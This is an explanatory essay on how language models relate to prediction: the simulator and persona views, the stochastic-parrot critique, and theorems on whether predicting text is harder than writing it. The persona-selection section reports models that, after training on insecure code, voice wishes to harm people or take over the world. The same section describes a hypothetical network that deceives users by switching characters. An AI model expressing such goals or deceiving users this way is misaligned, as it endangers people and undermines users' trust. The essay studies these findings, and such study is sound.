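Most of the examples in this debate involve one author and one text, such as a doctor's report or a pupil's sum. But the same network predicts text by doctors, pupils, novelists and liars, while people who use an assistant seem to meet one particular character. The simulator view is an attempt to explain how the network relates to all these characters. Some critics reply that there is nothing behind the characters except patterns of words. Others think that "predictor" describes how the network learned, and that we can infer little from it about what the network became.

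### The network as a rule for continuing text

In September 2022, a writer who uses the name janus proposed calling models such as GPT simulators. Janus compares the trained network to the laws of physics. Those laws govern everything a student does in an exam, but we attribute a wrong answer to the student, because another student obeying the same laws may get it right. Similarly, the network applies one rule for continuing text, and different prompts start different characters under that rule. Janus calls these characters simulacra and attributes goals and knowledge to them rather than to the network. If the text is a story about a thief and a detective, the network continues both parts without aiming for either character to win.

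Janus considers "imitator" too narrow, because a prompt can describe a person who appears nowhere in the training text, and the network will still continue that person's speech. Janus also rejects the idea that the network is an agent whose goal is to predict well. Such an agent would try to make its task easier, for example by steering conversations towards repetitive text. But a base model learns only from existing text, so training never rewards it for steering.

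"Predictor" describes what the network does with the text it is given, while "simulator" describes what happens when a program repeatedly samples from the predictions. Janus uses "simulator" for the network itself. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) defines the simulator as the base model together with the sampling loop and a suitable interface. Under this definition, the predictor is one component of the simulator.

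Shanahan and colleagues describe how a base model becomes a conversation partner. Before the user's first message, the developer inserts hidden text that introduces a dialogue, describes the assistant and gives sample exchanges. The most plausible continuation is then the reply such an assistant would give. As the conversation grows, it can outweigh the description, and the user may lead the model into a different role. Users who provoke threats or insults this way sometimes believe they have exposed the model's true nature. Shanahan and colleagues answer that a base model has no true voice, and that it can play unpleasant characters because its training text contains them.

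They also point out a weakness in the comparison with acting. An actor usually knows the part in advance, but a model does not settle on one character before it starts. They illustrate this with the game of 20 questions, in which one player thinks of an object and the other tries to guess it. A model playing the first player does not choose an object at the start. It gives answers consistent with its earlier ones, and at the end it names an object that fits them all.

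The finished text may not show this. Suppose people playing the game think of a cat, a dog or a canary equally often, and the first question is whether the animal has four legs. One third of games go "yes, cat", one third "yes, dog" and one third "no, canary". An exact predictor gives "yes" a probability of two thirds, and after "yes" it gives the cat and the dog one half each. Sampling from it produces each game a third of the time, the same as with people. The difference appears only if we go back to the "yes" and ask for the animal again. A person who had thought of a cat would say "cat" every time, but the model would say "dog" in half of the repeats. A model can therefore match human text exactly without doing what the people did. Shanahan and colleagues note that a model could commit to an object by first writing it in notes the user does not see.

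### Whether "simulator" adds anything to "predictor"

A reviewer on LessWrong objected that janus's word "simulator" is either wrong or nearly meaningless when applied to GPT. Weather forecasters simulate the atmosphere by calculating its state a few minutes ahead and repeating the calculation until they reach tomorrow. To simulate an author in this sense, GPT would have to run a model of the author's mind forward in time, and the reviewer doubted that it handles arithmetic or pages of hashes this way. If "simulator" means only that GPT produces text step by step, the word also fits many other programs, such as AlphaZero, which DeepMind trained to win board games and which plays out games move by move.

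Janus's defenders accept the weaker meaning of "simulator". In their view, the text changes at each step and the network is the rule that changes it, but they make no claim about what happens inside the network during a step. They deny that this makes the word empty. If AlphaZero took over one of Magnus Carlsen's games after 20 moves, it would not play on in Carlsen's style, because its training favoured winning moves. A base model is trained to continue a game as its players would, whether they are weak or strong. As a rule of thumb for guessing what a base model will write, one defender suggested working out what real process most probably produced the text so far, and then what that process would write next. The reviewer replied that this only restates the training task.

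The reviewer is right about the rule of thumb, and another defender conceded that "simulator" is no more accurate than "next-token predictor". The word is still useful for interpreting tests. If a model gets a sum wrong in a text that reads like a careless pupil's homework, it may be imitating the pupil, and the same model may get the sum right in a text that reads like a textbook. People who forget this tend to claim that a model lacks an ability that someone later brings out with a different prompt.

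The word "simulator" can also mislead. The reviewer had met readers who inferred that a simulator of people could never outdo people. Janus had argued the opposite, citing a system called the Decision Transformer, which performed well after learning from records of random behaviour. For example, suppose the records describe people who wander through a maze at random, and each record begins with the number of steps the person took to get out. If we give an exact predictor the lowest possible number, it will produce one of the shortest routes, although none of the wanderers knew the way. This works better than labelling chess games "White wins", because random wanderers try every turning, but human players almost never try certain strong moves.

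### The assistant as a selected character

Janus and Shanahan et al. mainly described base models. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) apply the idea to assistants such as Claude, which their employer, Anthropic, develops. They propose that the network learns to simulate many characters while learning to predict text, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. In their account, each post-training example is evidence about what kind of character the Assistant is.

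This would explain a strange result. Researchers trained models to give insecure code in reply to simple programming requests, and the models began to express a desire to harm people or take over the world. A person who secretly puts security holes in other people's programs is more likely than most to be malicious. When researchers reworded the requests to ask for insecure code, training on the same code no longer had this effect, which fits the explanation, since a helpful person might well write insecure code on request.

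Marks and colleagues also discuss behaviour that looks less human, such as saying that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. They suggest that the network is still portraying a competent assistant but lacks the ability to do it well. This may be true, but few observations can count against the account if human-like behaviour supports it and other behaviour is explained as a poor portrayal. Marks and colleagues do say that text serving some purpose other than portraying the character would count against it.

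They are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the character explains. At one extreme, the network can be pictured as a "shoggoth", a monster from horror fiction, which has its own goals and wears the Assistant as a mask. At the other, it resembles an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no goals of its own. There are also possibilities in between. Suppose a network can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops at 2020. If developers train it to deny knowledge of the 2024 Olympics, it might learn to switch from Alice to Bob whenever the subject comes up, which would deceive users even though neither character lied.

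One of their experiments shows that a post-trained model is not purely a predictor. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user is about to flip a coin. If it lands heads, the model will get an exercise about dice, and if it lands tails, the model will have to help poison a city's water supply. The model had to complete the user's sentence about how the coin landed. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over 50 variations of the text, the base model typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability. For a fair coin, the base model's forecast has a loss of 1 bit per flip, and Claude's would average more than 3 bits. The experiment does not show whether the network has acquired preferences of its own or the Assistant's preferences are affecting the text it writes for other people.

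### The argument that models handle only the form of language

The linguist Emily Bender thinks readers supply the meaning they find in a model's text. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Bender, Gebru and colleagues describe a language model as a system that stitches together pieces of language from its training data "without any reference to meaning". "Stochastic" means that chance plays a part in which pieces it uses.

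*polly wants a better argument*, an essay critical of this view, traces the view's core to a 2020 paper by Bender and Alexander Koller. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate by them. Those intentions concern things outside language, and a text contains only the expressions. They imagine an intelligent octopus that listens in on the messages two people send each other by undersea cable. It may learn to predict the replies very well, but it has never seen a coconut, and they argue that nothing in the messages can connect the word "coconut" to the fruit. If the octopus took over one side of the conversation, it could keep up small talk but would fail when the other person needed help with something new.

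The argument is right that good prediction does not prove understanding. A program can predict the three-text language of "good morning", "good evening" and "bad luck" perfectly while knowing nothing about mornings or luck. There is nothing more to learn from those texts, but there is much more to learn from hospital records, because their words depend on what is happening in the patients' bodies. Bender could answer that a network that learns from this dependence has still learned only patterns among words. The dispute is then about whether such patterns count as "meaning", and the answer would not change how accurately the network predicts a test result. According to the critical essay, too, the argument is irrelevant even if it is true.

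"Recombining word statistics" is also a broader description than it sounds. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ sequences of ten tokens, and no training text contains more than a tiny fraction of them. A network therefore cannot predict well just by looking up what followed the same words before. It has to learn regularities that carry over to new sequences, and the phrase doesn't specify how much those regularities reflect the world.

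In a lecture covered by the student newspaper The Student Life in *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’*, Bender makes the stronger claim that when a model's output is correct, "that is just by chance", and compares asking it questions to consulting a Magic 8 Ball. The toy's replies are random and don't depend on the question, but a model reliably answers "Paris" when asked for the capital of France. A weaker version of the claim is correct for base models. Their training rewards matching the text, whether or not the text is true, so if most authors repeat a mistake, a good predictor will predict it.

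### Prediction as a way of learning

Tyler Austin Harper made a similar case in *The Atlantic* in June 2025, writing that language models produce text by guessing likely words rather than by thinking. Kelsey Piper replied in *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (The Argument, 2026) that prediction is only one stage of training. Piper typed "who was the president in 1880" into the base version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, which continued with invented details about a president who resigned under fire. Current assistants answer the question, and Piper attributes almost all their intelligent behaviour to what developers do after the prediction stage.

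Piper acknowledges that GPT-2 is a small model, and the comparison probably gives later training too much credit. According to Marks and colleagues, a base model can work as a rudimentary assistant if the prompt sets up a suitable dialogue. Piper also points out that an assistant can write highly unpredictable text on request, which seems odd for a machine that produces likely words. A pure predictor could do this too, because a request for a surprising sentence makes one likely to come next.

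Some readers of Piper's article objected that later training only adds layers to a machine that still predicts tokens. Alexander answers them in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*. He argues that they confuse levels of explanation, and compares people and language models at four levels.

| Level | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| What designed the learning method | Evolution, which favours survival and reproduction | Companies, which seek profit |
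| How most learning happens | Predicting the next sensory input | Predicting the next token |
| What the learning builds | A model of the world, and methods such as carrying the one | Probably also a model of the world, and similar methods |
| How the machinery carries it out | Patterns of activity in neurons | Patterns such as the helix that tracks line length |

Evolution shaped the human brain for reproduction, but people don't think about reproduction while they do sums, and a monk can choose celibacy. Alexander concludes that a network shaped by prediction need not be thinking about which token comes next when it solves a problem. He admits the comparison is "slightly off", because evolution belongs on the first level and token prediction on the second. He uses it because more people know about evolution than about the theory that brains learn by prediction.

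The mismatch matters more than Alexander allows. Doing a sum has only a remote effect on how many children someone has, so evolution puts little direct pressure on the steps of the sum. Training, by contrast, scores a base model on every token, and the scored probabilities are its entire output. The comparison with sensory prediction is closer, but a base model's output is its forecast, whereas people also move and speak, and what they say is not simply a forecast of what they will hear. This objection does not refute his point about the inside of the network, because scoring the output does not dictate how the network computes it.

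One of Piper's commenters argued that models at every stage are next-token predictors, since later training only shifts the probabilities. This is correct as a description of the output, because Claude and ChatGPT still assign a probability to every token and a program still samples from the list. But by the chain rule, any source of text has next-token probabilities, including a novelist. Somebody who knew the novelist well enough could write them down, but a reader couldn't learn from the list how the novelist thinks. After post-training, the probabilities may also stop being good forecasts, as Claude's 88% for heads shows. Still, because the output is a list of probabilities, developers can change a model's writing by adjusting the temperature, and a model can play 20 questions without having chosen an object.

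Alexander goes beyond his own argument when he says the third level looks like "good, normal thinking" in both people and AIs. If the training task does not show that a network is shallow, it also does not show that the network reasons as people do, and researchers have to look inside the network to find out.

### Where the positions disagree

Many of these labels can apply to the same model at once. The disagreements that remain concern five questions.

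- How hard is it to predict a text, compared with writing one? Yudkowsky thinks prediction can be far harder. Christiano and Kulveit agree about perfect prediction, but doubt that this tells us much about networks that are far from perfect.
- Does better prediction lead to better writing? Janus expects samples to become indistinguishable from the training text as the loss falls. Bender accepts that the text is fluent and denies that this makes it reliable.
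- Can a model become more skilled than the people who wrote its training text? The engineers whom Yudkowsky set out to answer thought not. Yudkowsky, Christiano and janus all think it can.
- What happens inside the network? Kulveit expects it to copy many human methods, Yudkowsky expects mostly unfamiliar ones, and Bender sees only patterns of linguistic form. The simulator view, on its defenders' reading, is silent about this.
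- How much does post-training change? Marks and colleagues think it mainly selects and refines a character that the network could already play. Piper credits it with most of what makes assistants intelligent, and Piper's critic thinks that nearly all the information was in the base model beforehand.

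## Is predicting a text provably harder than writing one?

An exact predictor can always be used to write text, because sampling from it reproduces the authors' texts with the right frequencies. But if one-way functions exist, a fast program can write certain texts that no fast program can predict from left to right. Yudkowsky's examples of factors and hashes suggest this, and computer scientists have proved it.

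A one-way function is fast to compute and hard to reverse. Multiplying two large primes is the best-known candidate. Nobody has proved that any such function exists, and a proof would also prove that P ≠ NP. In these theorems, "fast" means polynomial time, where the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the text.

### Six pages of factors

Suppose an author chooses two different primes from 3, 5, 7 and 11, with every pair equally likely. The author writes the product and then the primes, smaller first. This gives six possible pages, from "15 = 3 × 5" to "77 = 7 × 11". For simplicity, each number counts as one token.

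The author's choice of pair is unpredictable, so even the best predictor loses log₂ 6 = 2.585 bits on the product. A predictor that can factor loses nothing more on the primes. One that can divide but not factor has to rely on how often each first prime appears, which is 3 on half the pages, 5 on a third and 7 on a sixth, so it loses another 1.459 bits on average. It then computes the second prime by division, with no further loss.

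If the text instead lists the primes before their product, the same predictor reaches the minimum loss, because it only has to multiply.

| Order of the page | Can the predictor factor? | First number | Second number | Third number | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product, then primes | Yes | 2.585 | 0 | 0 | 2.585 bits |
| Product, then primes | No | 2.585 | 1.459 | 0 | 4.044 bits |
| Primes, then product | No | 1.459 | 1.126 | 0 | 2.585 bits |

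The entropy is the same in both orders, as the chain rule requires. The order changes only the calculation that each step demands.

Factoring 77 is easy, so the second row describes an unusually weak predictor, but with large primes every predictor anyone knows how to build would be in the same position. Cao and Vempala analyze this case in an appendix. Their texts have the form "The prime factors of m are p₁ × p₂", padded to n characters, with random primes of n/4 digits each. They assume that, for long enough numbers, no fast algorithm factors such a product more than 1% of the time.

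A program that can write the page in any order can produce exactly the right distribution by drawing random numbers until it has two primes, multiplying them and printing the page. But for every fast next-token model, there is a length beyond which the statistical distance between its pages and the authors' pages is at least 0.99. This distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no text in common. At 0.99, an ideal judge who reads one page, equally likely to come from either source, can identify the source at least 99.5% of the time.

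Anyone with a model that continued such pages correctly could factor any product m by giving the model the words "The prime factors of m are", with the number in place of m, and reading the factors from its continuation.

If a judge checks only the arithmetic, a model can still pass by printing the same memorised pair of primes and their product every time.

### Any one-way function will do

Factoring is only one example. Arnon, Bogdanov and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling*, ask more generally which texts a program can write one token at a time. They model a language model as a sequential sampler, which has a separate randomised program for each position in the text. Each program reads everything written so far and draws the next token. The programs must be of polynomial size, but there are no other limits on the architecture or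 training.

Let f be any one-way function, meaning one that is easy to compute but hard to reverse. An author picks a random input X, computes f(X), and writes f(X) followed by X. A sequential sampler that has written f(X) must then find an input that produces it, which means reversing f. Yudkowsky's page of hashes has this form.

Arnon and colleagues trace the factoring version to a 2023 observation by Wu. They also describe a 2021 result by Lin and colleagues, which covers only models that can efficiently compute the probability of every next token. The samplers that Arnon and colleagues study only have to draw the token, so a proof that these samplers fail covers more systems.

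Building on 2012 work by Vadhan and Zheng, they also give an exact test for which texts a fast sequential sampler cannot closely imitate. The test compares the real uncertainty about each next token with the largest uncertainty that a fast observer could mistake for it. On the product-first pages, the product determines the first prime, so the real uncertainty about that prime is zero. The uncertainty appears to be 1.459 bits to an observer who cannot factor. The pseudoentropy gap is the difference between apparent and real uncertainty, summed over the whole text. A fast sequential sampler can come close to the text's true distribution in KL divergence if and only if this gap is small.

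The test does not involve training. Even an engineer who knew exactly how the authors worked and set every parameter by hand could not build a fast sampler for a text with a large gap, so more data and better training do not help.

Conversely, a 1990 result of Impagliazzo and Levin implies that if every easily computed function were easy to reverse on typical inputs, a fast program could sample, token by token, any text that a fast program can write. So, apart from some technicalities about input lengths, prediction can be much harder than writing if and only if one-way functions exist. Arnon and colleagues consider it unreasonable to suppose that they don't, since that would rule out cryptography, though they add, "We may be in for surprises!"

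Reversing the order made the factoring page easy to write, but the output of a pseudorandom generator is hard to sample in any fixed order. Arnon and colleagues therefore also study programs that can insert a token anywhere in the text. Such a program can write the two primes and then put their product in front of them. It can also reproduce the output of some specially built pseudorandom generators, but under a stronger assumption it still cannot produce some easily written texts. People who draft the end of a text before the beginning write more like this program than like a sequential sampler.

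### The price of a private memory

A person who writes a factoring page remembers the primes while writing the product, but a language model that simply samples tokens has no private memory in which to keep them. It may store intermediate results to save time, but it could recompute all of them from the visible text.

Suppose a sampler carries k bits of hidden information from each token to the next. Arnon and colleagues show how to replace it with a sampler that carries none, though the computation required grows roughly as 2ᵏ. The replacement has to infer the hidden information from the visible text. It works through the text from the start, running many copies of the original sampler at each position. It keeps the hidden states of the copies whose output matches the actual token, and starts the next position's copies from those states. At the end of the text, it picks one of the remaining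 states and uses it to generate the next token. The number of copies has to grow with the number of possible states, which is 2ᵏ for k bits.

For k = 20 there are about a million states, and an ordinary computer can try them all. For k = 128, a common length for a secret key, there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸. A machine that tried a billion billion states per second would need around ten trillion years to finish.

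The figure of 2ᵏ is an upper bound on the computation needed. Arnon and colleagues prove that no method that estimates the hidden state from independent samples alone can do much better, but a method that avoids sampling might. For a pseudorandom generator, they know of no method better than trying all the seeds.

A small memory therefore makes little difference. In 20 questions, a secret choice between a cat, a dog and a canary takes less than two bits to store, and a model can match the transcripts without that memory. Two secret 300-digit primes, by contrast, take about 2,000 bits.

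Many current assistants have a private memory because they write notes that the reader doesn't see. One inference from the theorems is that such an assistant can write factoring pages that it could not predict. In its notes, it picks two large primes and multiplies them. It then prints the product, followed by the primes. If it picks primes as the authors do, its pages have the same distribution as theirs, so it is a perfect generator of these pages. But when it reads a product that somebody else has written, its notes don't contain the primes. It then has to factor the product like any other predictor, so it predicts the pages poorly.

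Such an assistant could not even calculate the next-token probabilities of its own visible text. Calculating them after a given product would reveal the first prime one token at a time, which amounts to factoring the product.

Fortnow (2026) points out in *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?* that leading networks have only about a hundred layers but can carry out any polynomial-time calculation by writing down intermediate steps or running code. This would be enough for a 300-digit multiplication, but factoring large numbers is assumed to require more than a polynomial amount of computation.

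### Sampling a text and computing its probability

Fortnow describes the same divide with two standard terms. A distribution is sampleable if a fast randomised program can produce texts with the right frequencies. It is computable if a fast program can compute the total probability of all texts up to and including a given one in alphabetical order. This is equivalent to computing every next-token probability quickly. Every computable distribution is sampleable, but the reverse is false if one-way functions exist. Fortnow's example is again f(X) followed by X.

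For a text that somebody else has started, Fortnow considers drawing the next token and giving its probability roughly equivalent tasks, although people sometimes take the above to mean that drawing is much easier. A program that can continue any given text correctly can be run a thousand times from the same point, and if "morning" comes up 500 times, its probability is about one half. The difficulty lies in continuing from a beginning that the program did not choose, such as somebody else's hash.

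Fortnow then asks what a model should do with text it cannot predict, such as 1,000 bits that a pseudorandom generator produces from a 128-bit seed. He proves that any fast predictor that does at least as well as guessing must assign nearly the same probability to every string. Its log loss is therefore about 1,000 bits, although the text's entropy is at most 128 bits.

He considers this a strength of the method. Much of what people write has causes too complicated for the model to trace, and a model that has to give probabilities can treat those causes as chance and still learn the rest.

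### Prediction and compression

A good predictor can compress text by giving short codes to likely texts. In *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression*, Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026) find that a good compressor can be turned into a predictor if it preserves order, meaning that sorting the codes also sorts the texts.

Arithmetic coding, the standard method for this conversion, divides the line from 0 to 1 among the texts in alphabetical order, in proportion to their probabilities, and then picks a short binary code inside each text's share. In the three-text language, where "bad luck" has a probability of 40% and "good evening" and "good morning" have 30% each, this can give the codes 00, 100 and 11, respectively. These codes average 2.3 bits, compared with an entropy of 1.57 bits. Mazor and colleagues use the fact that the length of a text's code, when produced this way, never exceeds the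 model's log loss on that text by more than 2 bits.

Decoding random bits turns the code back into a model. A quarter of random strings start with 00, which decodes to "bad luck". Strings that match no code go to the next text in order, so those starting with 01 yield "good evening" and those starting with 101 yield "good morning". The resulting model gives "bad luck" a probability of 25% and the other two texts 37.5% each. Its average loss is 1.65 bits, which is less than the average code length. In general, the model's loss is never greater than the code length.

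Because the codes are in order, all texts that start with "good" occupy one unbroken range. A program can find both ends by repeatedly halving the interval it is searching, and the size of the range gives the probability of "good".

The conversion fails without the condition on order. A factoring page is easy to compress, because the compressor can store only the primes and the decoder can multiply them to restore the product. But this changes the order of the pages. "35 = 5 × 7" comes before "39 = 3 × 13" when pages are sorted by product, but after it when they are sorted by the smaller prime. A fast compressor that kept the pages in order of their products would solve the factoring problem. Given a product, anyone could decode a code from the middle of the range, check whether the resulting page had a larger or smaller product, and discard half the codes. For 2,000-bit codes, about 2,000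 such steps would find the page that lists the product's primes.

Mazor and colleagues prove that if one-way functions exist, some texts can be compressed down to their entropy, yet every fast next-token model has an excess loss on them that grows at least in proportion to the length of the text. If no one-way functions exist, even in a weak sense, any good compressor can be converted into a fast next-token model with a small error. They suggest that these results explain why predictors built from ordinary compression programs perform so poorly. They also mention a simpler explanation, that language models have far more computing power than compression programs.

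### When a good predictor exists but training cannot find it

These results all concern whether a fast predictor exists. Fortnow gives a case where one exists but training cannot find it. Suppose every page shows an encrypted message followed by the original message, always using the same secret key. A network could store the short key in its parameters, decrypt the first half of the page, and predict the second half perfectly. But a training procedure that reliably found the key from examples would break the cipher.

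With public-key encryption, anyone can look up the key for encrypting, but only one person holds the key for decrypting. A program could easily learn to write pages that show an encrypted message followed by the original, because it could make up the message and encrypt it before writing the page. It could not learn to predict such pages, because it would have to decrypt each message without the key.

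Learning theorists have contrasted writing with several other tasks, not all of which are next-token prediction. In *On the Learnability of Discrete Distributions* (1994), Michael Kearns and colleagues distinguish learning a generator, which produces new examples, from learning an evaluator, which gives the probability of a complete example. An evaluator for factoring pages is easy to build. It checks that the two numbers are prime and multiply to the product, then returns the same fixed probability for every valid page. The probability of a whole page is therefore easy to compute, even though the next-token probabilities that multiply to give it are hard to compute.

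Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan study a different problem in *Language Generation in the Limit* (2024). An opponent secretly picks a language from an infinite list and reveals its sentences one by one. The learner has to reach a point after which everything it writes is new and belongs to the language. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that this is always possible, although work going back to Mark Gold in 1967 shows that the learner often cannot identify the language. For example, suppose each language is the set of multiples of some number. After seeing 12, the learner can write 24, 36 and 48 without determining whether the number is 2, 3 or 12, because every language on the list that contains 12 also contains them.

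The learner in this game may ignore most of the language forever, like the model that never writes "bad luck". The theorem therefore separates writing acceptable text from knowing its source, but it does not consider log loss or computing time. In *Generation through the Lens of Learning Theory* (2024), Li, Raman and Tewari use "prediction" in a different sense, to mean judging whether a given example belongs to the target set. They find some problems in which a learner can generate but not predict, and others in which it can predict but not generate. Prediction is therefore not harder than generation under every definition of the two words.

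### Is factoring still hard?

A fast factoring algorithm would overturn Cao and Vempala's example, but the general result would still hold for any function that is still one-way. A large quantum computer would factor quickly, so they assume only that factoring is hard for ordinary computers.

In late November 2026, rumours spread that an AI company had broken RSA, whose security depends on the difficulty of factoring. Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reported that the rumours were false. The papers Anthropic then released were about lattices, the basis of a different family of encryption schemes.

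In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They withheld the methods and did not name the affected systems, but outsiders had already begun to guess which ones they were. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collects reactions to a related warning from the US National Security Agency. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda thought that widely used 256-bit elliptic curves were probably affected and that RSA might be fine for the time being. Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, had been briefed and advised people to assume that both were affected. According to a *New York Times* report summarised in *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today’s Encryption* (Tangermann,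 2026), the weakness is in elliptic-curve cryptography, which relies on a different mathematical problem from factoring.

Nobody has published a fast method of factoring, and it is still reasonable to assume none is available. But functions such as multiplication are only candidate one-way functions, and the episode shows that a candidate can fail after decades of use.

AI helped set a factoring record in 2026, using a slow method. RSA-896 is a 270-digit number from an old public challenge. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives its two 135-digit prime factors, found with Claude on 19 September. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that Claude adapted existing factoring software to run on graphics processors (GPUs), and that the job took ten days and about 30 GPU-years. *Claudeが2048台のGPUで因数分解したRSA-896の話* (technews, 2026), a Japanese summary of Weis's account, adds that Claude coordinated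 the work on up to 2,048 otherwise idle GPUs, that the underlying algorithm did not become meaningfully faster, and that 2,048-bit RSA keys are not affected.

Here Claude organised a long calculation, and the network did not produce the factors by predicting the next token. A predictor given a page with RSA-896 on it in August would have needed a calculation of about this size to predict the first digit of the factor with any confidence. Now that Weis has published the answer, a new model can memorise it, which lowers the loss only on that page. The pages with 300-digit primes are much harder still to predict, because the products of those primes are nearly as long as a 2,048-bit RSA number.

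### Ordinary prose

The theorems prove that some texts are far easier to write than to predict, but not that newspaper articles or novels are among them. To find out, researchers would have to measure the pseudoentropy gap of ordinary prose, which requires knowing its true entropy, and nobody does. If the gap is small, the same theorem that shows fast next-token models fail on the factoring page guarantees that such a model could write very much as people do. Cao and Vempala's main theorem is also encouraging, but only within limits on the length of text and the kind of judge.

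The hardest cases may also be too rare to affect training much. Suppose one web page in a million contained a 600-digit number followed by its two prime factors, and pages averaged 1,000 tokens. A model that could not factor would lose about 1,000 extra bits on each such page, raising its average loss by a millionth of a bit per token.

Many of Yudkowsky's other examples are hard for a different reason. When a doctor copies an ammonia level from a laboratory report, the earlier text may not determine the number. Even a predictor with unlimited computing time would then be uncertain, and its loss would be part of the text's entropy. One-way functions are relevant only where the earlier text determines what comes next but the calculation takes too long. Ordinary prose probably contains a good deal of uncertainty that no amount of computation can remove. The solution to a puzzle or the last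 line of a proof may be hard to predict partly because of the calculation required, but in most such cases people can do the calculation too, given time.

The theorems also don't rank predictors against people, because the proofs compare someone who knows a secret with someone who has to recover it. The author has that advantage whether the reader is a person or a network. For example, a mathematician who reads another author's 600-digit product cannot name the factors either.

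## Does a good predictor write good text?

An exact predictor is also an exact generator, but no real model is exact. When a model generates text, its earlier output becomes part of its input, so one odd token can lead to another. Researchers call this problem exposure bias, because training exposes the model only to text that people wrote. They disagree about how much it harms the output.

### The argument that errors multiply

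Yann LeCun (2024), then chief AI scientist at Meta, made the pessimistic case on a lecture slide. If each token has probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. When e is 1%, that probability is 37% for 100 tokens and 0.004% for 1,000. Halving e only doubles the length a model can reach with the same chance of success. LeCun concluded that autoregressive language models "are doomed" without a major redesign. According to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, he said again at a New York University seminar in September 2025 that they are doomed.

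The arithmetic is correct, so the argument depends on whether its assumptions about errors hold. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026) lists three: the error rate is the same at every position, errors are independent, and the model can never recover from an error.

If errors are not independent, the same average error rate can affect far fewer answers. Suppose a model gets 10% of tokens wrong on one subject in ten and makes no errors on the others. Its average error rate is 1%, but about 90% of its 1,000-token answers contain no errors.

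Being able to recover from errors makes a similar difference. Suppose each token has a 1% chance of sending the text off track, and each token written while off track has a 10% chance of bringing it back. The text is then on track about 91% of the time, however long it gets. *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* makes this point about written-out reasoning, in which a model can revise a wrong answer.

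LeCun could reply that an answer stays within the correct set if the model later corrects its mistake. The formula would then apply only to fatal errors, but their rate may be far below 1%. A model that gets 90% of its 1,000-token answers right has an average e of about 0.01%. Current assistants often write thousands of tokens of working before a correct answer, and they could almost never do this if 1% of tokens were fatal errors.

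### Lessons from imitation learning

Robotics researchers studied this problem before it became prominent in language models. In imitation learning, a program learns from records of an expert, such as a driver, and then acts alone. A small steering error can take the car to a part of the road where the expert never drove, so the program has no examples to follow there. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) derived a bound on the total resulting error that grows with the square of the task's length.

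Suppose the program has a 0.1% chance of a first mistake at each step, and everything it does from then on is wrong. On average, it will take about 5 wrong steps in a task of 100 steps and about 19 in a task of 200. If it could recover immediately from each mistake, the figures would be 0.1 and 0.2. One remedy is to let the program drive and have the expert show what to do wherever it ends up. For a language model, this would mean having people continue the model's own flawed drafts.

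Foster, Block and Misra (2024) show in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that training on log loss can avoid the problem without this extra help. They assume that one of the models available to the training procedure matches the expert exactly, that the model uses the same parameters at every step, and that the total score for a task stays within a fixed range. Under these conditions, the number of examples needed does not depend on the length of the task.

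The rough reason is that longer texts give a model more chances to go wrong, but training on them also provides more evidence against a wrong model. Suppose training on 1,000 texts rules out every model with a total excess loss of more than 10 nats. (A nat is the unit of log loss with natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits.) The remaining models have an excess loss of at most 0.01 nats per text, whether the texts are 100 tokens long or 10,000, so they have to be more accurate per token when the texts are longer.

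Foster and colleagues tested this on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, and the imitator's shortfall did not grow as the task got longer. In simplified experiments with language, performance also depended little on length, though they call these results more nuanced.

Probably no finite network can match the whole internet exactly. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, therefore study what happens when none of the available models is exact. In an extreme example, 99% of training texts are spotless, 1% contain a single misprint, and only two models are available. One writes only spotless texts, and the other makes a misprint at 1% of tokens. The first matches the training texts 99% of the time, but it gives misprints zero probability, so its log loss is infinite. Log loss therefore favours the second model,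 even though it makes about ten misprints in every 1,000 tokens.

Rohatgi and colleagues prove that a milder version of this can happen even when no model gives a real text zero probability. In the worst case, any training method that adds up a penalty for each token produces a model whose error, relative to that of the best available model, grows in proportion to the length of the text. Another method avoids this growth but takes an impractical amount of computation. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient method can remove the growth entirely, even for a simple family of models. The theorems do not show how close real language models come to the worst case.

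### Could any test tell the difference?

Cao and Vempala ask how well a test can separate a model's text from real text. The test, called a distinguisher, takes the beginning of a real document and the next k tokens, which come either from the same document or from the model. It outputs yes or no, for example according to whether the passage contains a grammatical mistake. Its advantage is the difference between how often it outputs yes for the model's text and for the real text, averaged over all positions in the document. A test that finds mistakes in 60% of the model's passages and 10% of the real ones has an advantage of 0.5.

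They prove that for a document of n tokens,

advantage ≤ √(k × KL / 2n)

where KL is the KL divergence for the whole document, in nats. Dividing it by n gives the model's excess loss per token. If this is 0.01 nats and the test reads 50 tokens, the bound is √(50 × 0.01 / 2) = 0.5.

| Excess loss per token | 10-token window | 50-token window | 200-token window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 nats | 0.22 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
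| 0.001 nats | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| 0.0001 nats | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

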